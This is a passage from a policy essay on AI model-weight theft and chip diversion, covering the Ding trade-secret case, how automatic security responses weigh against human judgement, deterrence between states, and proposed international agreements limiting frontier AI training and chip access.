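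On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought that too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution and a fine. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

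Trade-secret law suits stolen weights better than the reporting laws in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to have been physically hurt. Prosecutors charged Ding with taking the secrets for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this would injure Google. The espionage counts failed because they depended on his knowledge or intentions regarding a foreign government, and facts of that kind make poor red lines. Trade-secret law also protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which is presumably why prosecutors described Google's guards, badges and login checks at such length in the indictment. A developer that secured its weights carelessly could therefore lose a trade-secret case over their theft.

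It is hard to say how much Ding's sentence will deter others. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, but he received less than one year in total. An engineer with a good salary and a family may still find that frightening. A state's hackers working from their own country have little reason to expect any sentence.

### Automatic responses and human judgement

Google's alarm worked in December 2023, but Google responded poorly. Ding gave a plausible explanation, and Google apparently settled for a signed promise. According to NDTV Profit, he downloaded the stolen material onto his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google, which must have been after he signed. If Google had automatically searched the full transfer history of anyone who uploaded confidential files to a personal account, it would probably have found the other uploads three weeks sooner. The search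 would have done little harm to an innocent employee.

An automatic response is credible because a thief can't talk his way out of it and a manager can't put it off. The drawback is what it costs when the alarm is false. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ is the loss that the response would prevent and $C$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm, an automatic response is worthwhile when

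$$pL > (1-p)\,C$$

The detector described earlier raised 36,500 false alarms for each real theft. If responding to the real theft would prevent a $100 million loss, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as each false alarm costs less than about $2,700. Holding a transfer for ten minutes while someone checks it surely costs less than that. Switching off a service for a day, at a loss of $10 million, would be worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a 9 per cent chance of being real.

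Developers should therefore automate the responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and leave people to decide on the more disruptive ones. The June order to Anthropic illustrates how disruptive a blunt response can be, since it took two models away from all their users for more than two weeks.

People with discretion can argue themselves out of an expensive response, as the fate of Anthropic's pause pledge suggests. A developer could reduce this problem by making training stop automatically and requiring a decision to restart it. For example, if its security team couldn't rule out a theft within 24 hours of an alarm, training of the next model would stop until two named people outside the product team had signed a written reason to resume, which an external auditor would later read. An attacker who knew about this rule could set off false alarms to disrupt the company,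 or to annoy its staff until they weakened the rule, so the security team would have to treat a run of false alarms as a possible attack.

Governments have mostly kept their discretion, for instance over compute licences and sanctions for distillation. Discretion makes sense for penalties, which can do serious damage if officials accuse the wrong company. Reporting is much better suited to an automatic rule, because a mistaken report of stolen weights takes a developer and an official a few hours to deal with.

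## Red lines between states

The threat of prison does little to deter hackers who work for a government and never leave its territory. To protect weights and chips from a foreign state, a government has to credibly threaten something that state cares about.

### What a threat needs

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can keep to a limit without a formal agreement if the limit is easy for both sides to recognise. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple limit, but allowing some gas raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

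For a red line to work, the state that draws it must declare the limit, notice when someone crosses it and work out who did. The other side must also expect a response.

American policy on Syria had trouble with nearly all of this. In August 2012 President Obama said that his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". That is a "some gas" limit. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin several times on a small scale. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count. The United States blamed the Syrian government nine days later. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had used it, and Russia blamed the rebels. Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, but neither the full House nor the full Senate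 voted on them. Syria instead accepted a Russian proposal to give up its declared chemical weapons, about 1,300 tonnes.

Obama's defenders argue that the threat removed more weapons than air strikes would have. They may be right, but the line failed to deter the attack, and other governments could see that the American response had depended on a vote.

The conditions multiply. Let $s$ be the chance that a victim notices a theft, $a$ the chance that it then identifies the thief confidently enough to act, and $r$ the chance that it then responds. A state that would gain $B$ from the theft and lose $C$ from the response should hold back if

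$$s \cdot a \cdot r \cdot C > B$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, the chances are 50, 40 and 25 per cent for stolen weights. Multiplied together, they give 5 per cent, so the response would have to impose a loss more than 20 times the thief's gain. If the chances for diverted chips are 80, 75 and 50 per cent, a loss a little over three times the gain would be enough.

### Stolen weights and diverted chips

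A red line for model weights is easy to state, because "no copying" is as simple a rule as "no poison gas". Detecting a violation is much harder, since the original weights stay where they were. Identifying who is responsible is harder still, because investigators may trace a theft to a rented server without learning which government, if any, sponsored the theft. If they do find out, publishing the proof may reveal how they got it. It is also hard to make a threatened response credible, because no threat can bring the file back, and the US government has already delayed blacklisting Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with China.

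Diverted chips suit a red line better in most respects. Inspectors can count them and trace a serial number to a buyer, although this may not show whether a government was behind the purchase. The United States can respond by refusing further sales, which needs no vote and risks no lives. But China can retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

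The line for chips is less clear than it looks because American policy keeps changing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That same week, President Trump suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). He also said he would be fine with selling China no chips at all (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that the limit is negotiable.

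Good security avoids most of these problems, because a state that expects a theft to fail has little reason to try, even if nobody could trace the attempt to it afterwards.

### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a red line based on what a state does with AI, regardless of where the model weights came from. They expect "superintelligence", AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and worry that one state could use it to dominate the others. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for such dominance, with methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

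The proposal pairs the threat of sabotage with nonproliferation, which means keeping AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors. Nonproliferation requires guarding both weights and chips. The threat of sabotage is directed at rival states, while the denial of weights and chips is directed at terrorists and other hostile groups.

The proposal avoids part of the attribution problem. A state that fears a rival's project has to find it and judge how advanced it is, but doesn't have to prove that the rival stole anything. However, sabotage works better against a training run than against a stolen model. An attacker can corrupt the run or damage the chips, but a thief who has the finished model can keep spare copies offline.

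Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage requires security at the leading projects to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the work and sabotage it. On RAND's scale that is roughly SL3, since SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. A state that can get in to corrupt a training run can probably copy the weights as well. So a developer that reached SL5 would protect its weights from theft but weaken the deterrent.

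Escalation is the other main worry. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a ladder of options, most well short of war, in the hope that the threat alone would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it also risks military escalation. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. That seems a serious problem, because everyone else is asking developers for better security. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, but they are not neutral judges, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt instead.

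### A ceiling on training

MIRI researchers have drafted the agreement they would prefer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that superintelligence built with present methods could well lead to human extinction. They want to postpone it until it can be built safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition with three numerical limits:

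- Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

Existing models could stay in use. States outside the coalition would face export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them. If the controls didn't work, the coalition could turn to sanctions and visa bans, and then to disrupting those states' projects. The draft keeps sabotage as a last resort for enforcing an agreed rule. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

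Theft and attribution both matter less under this agreement. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and an unregistered cluster is a violation no matter who owns it or what is on it. By the 2024 estimate cited earlier, one copy of a large model needs a few dozen chips, more than the 16 that can go unmonitored. The limit wouldn't stop someone from running the 30-gigabyte hacking model in the earlier example, which needs far less hardware.

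One objection is that such low limits intrude on ordinary computing. Sixteen H100s are about 2 per cent of the number at which the November rule requires a licence. They would draw around 20 kilowatts, and Scher and colleagues put their price at about $500,000 in 2025. The rule wouldn't affect households, but inspectors could visit server rooms at university laboratories, hospitals and medium-sized companies. The ban on training would also cover much more than frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling.

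Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so it is better to start with low limits, which the parties could change later. They also hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections. Low limits make some sense if the aim is to prevent secret training. At 40 per cent of peak speed and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and five years to reach $10^{24}$. Even this threshold leaves a gap, because someone who secretly linked 21 such clusters could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days.

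Research could widen that gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, after five years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what takes about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Scher speculates that making such research illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because of penalties, stigma and lost investment. Researchers who carried on would be easier to find once they tested their ideas at scale, where many ideas that work in small experiments fail.

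The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspections. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. Much of the technology for remote checks needs years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, although inspectors with enough access could replace some of it.

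Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the agreement lacks political support today.

### Chips for members only

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international agency would certify states that regulate frontier AI properly. Certified states could import the most advanced chips, while others could not accumulate large numbers of them. Only a few countries would have to enforce the agreement at first, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

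The agreement would create a registry of chips and a "chain of custody" that makes the latest recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it. This would help with slow attribution, since investigators need only show that the chip is not at its registered location, without proving who smuggled it or why. It would work less well against a shell company with nothing to lose.

Belfield raises the objections that withholding chips gives outsiders a reason to smuggle them, make their own or find ways to train with less compute. He replies that export controls already create these incentives, and that chip diversion was small according to most assessments in 2024. The smuggling charges since then weaken that reply.

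The second objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, as critics say of the NPT. Gulf states that buy many chips but lack a strong AI regulator might resent this division. However, states can earn a certificate, so the division is less rigid than the nuclear one.

China might also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replied that export controls had cut China off from advanced chips altogether, so a route to certification would be an improvement. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. China can buy H200s under licence, and Bessent says it has ordered few of them while it develops its own chips. If a state doesn't much want what members get, it has little reason to join.

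The three proposals would treat a state outside them as follows.

| Proposal | What the outsider must not do | Access to chips | If it already has stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Make a bid for AI dominance | Denied to rogue actors | Rivals may sabotage a project that uses them |
| Scher and colleagues | Train powerful AI | Export controls, backed by sanctions and disruption | The coalition may withhold chips or disrupt its projects |
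| Belfield | Accumulate advanced chips without certification | Withheld | It can run them on any chips it has |

All of them depend more on controlling chips or projects than on recovering weights. That is sensible, but a state that already has plenty of its own chips would lose little by being outside Belfield's agreement.

### Members who leave

A state could join an agreement to limit frontier AI, import chips, learn from the other members and then withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how past treaties handled exit. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it before the notice ran out and withdrew again in 2003, though many members don't recognise the second withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause to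 leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which its limits would end altogether.

A limit on AI needs such a condition more than a ban on germ weapons does, because the limit also holds back useful work. Finke wants the condition to be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real risk, and verifiable. These criteria are close to the requirements that a threshold be meaningful and measurable, and they conflict in the same way. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show that AI has become safer. Progress in making AI safe would be a more accurate condition, but experts would argue about whether it had happened. An absence of accidents is easier to check, though someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one.

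Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because an outsider that suddenly obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit would need at least about four months to build the data centre. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

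Four months is also enough time to train a strong model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a departing member with 20,000 H100s could perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the first four months after leaving, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The other members could stop chip shipments during the notice period but could not easily recover the chips it already had. One possible remedy, suggested by Belfield, is to use chips that stop working without regular approval from another party. A state that expected to leave one day would be reluctant to buy them, and Nvidia's objection to remote kill switches also applies.

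Finke assumes, pessimistically, that members can't switch off one another's chips. The main penalty for cheating is then a damaged reputation, which is a weak deterrent to a state that thinks it is about to win.

### The US–China dialogue

No agreements like these are being publicly negotiated. On 25 September the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

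Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

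Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

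The published agenda includes neither the theft of weights nor limits on compute. The two governments disagree over compute, and China objected to the remote-access rule two days before it took effect. HeadTopics reports that neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. The leaders may have discussed them in private.

The planned incident channel between the US and China is the most likely place for the two states to address the transfer of weights. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for an alert is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each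 other. US law does not yet provide adequate reporting for weights, since California's and New York's laws require a report of stolen weights only after someone has been hurt.

Even with better reporting, Washington would be very unlikely to use the channel to report a theft that it suspected China of committing. It might report the theft if a criminal gang had taken a model that could attack hospitals in both countries. A narrow rule for that case could be worth negotiating. Each side would warn the other within, say, 72 hours of concluding that a non-state group had a usable copy of a dangerous model. Neither government would have to admit to spying or give up any chips.

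Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce still to settle.
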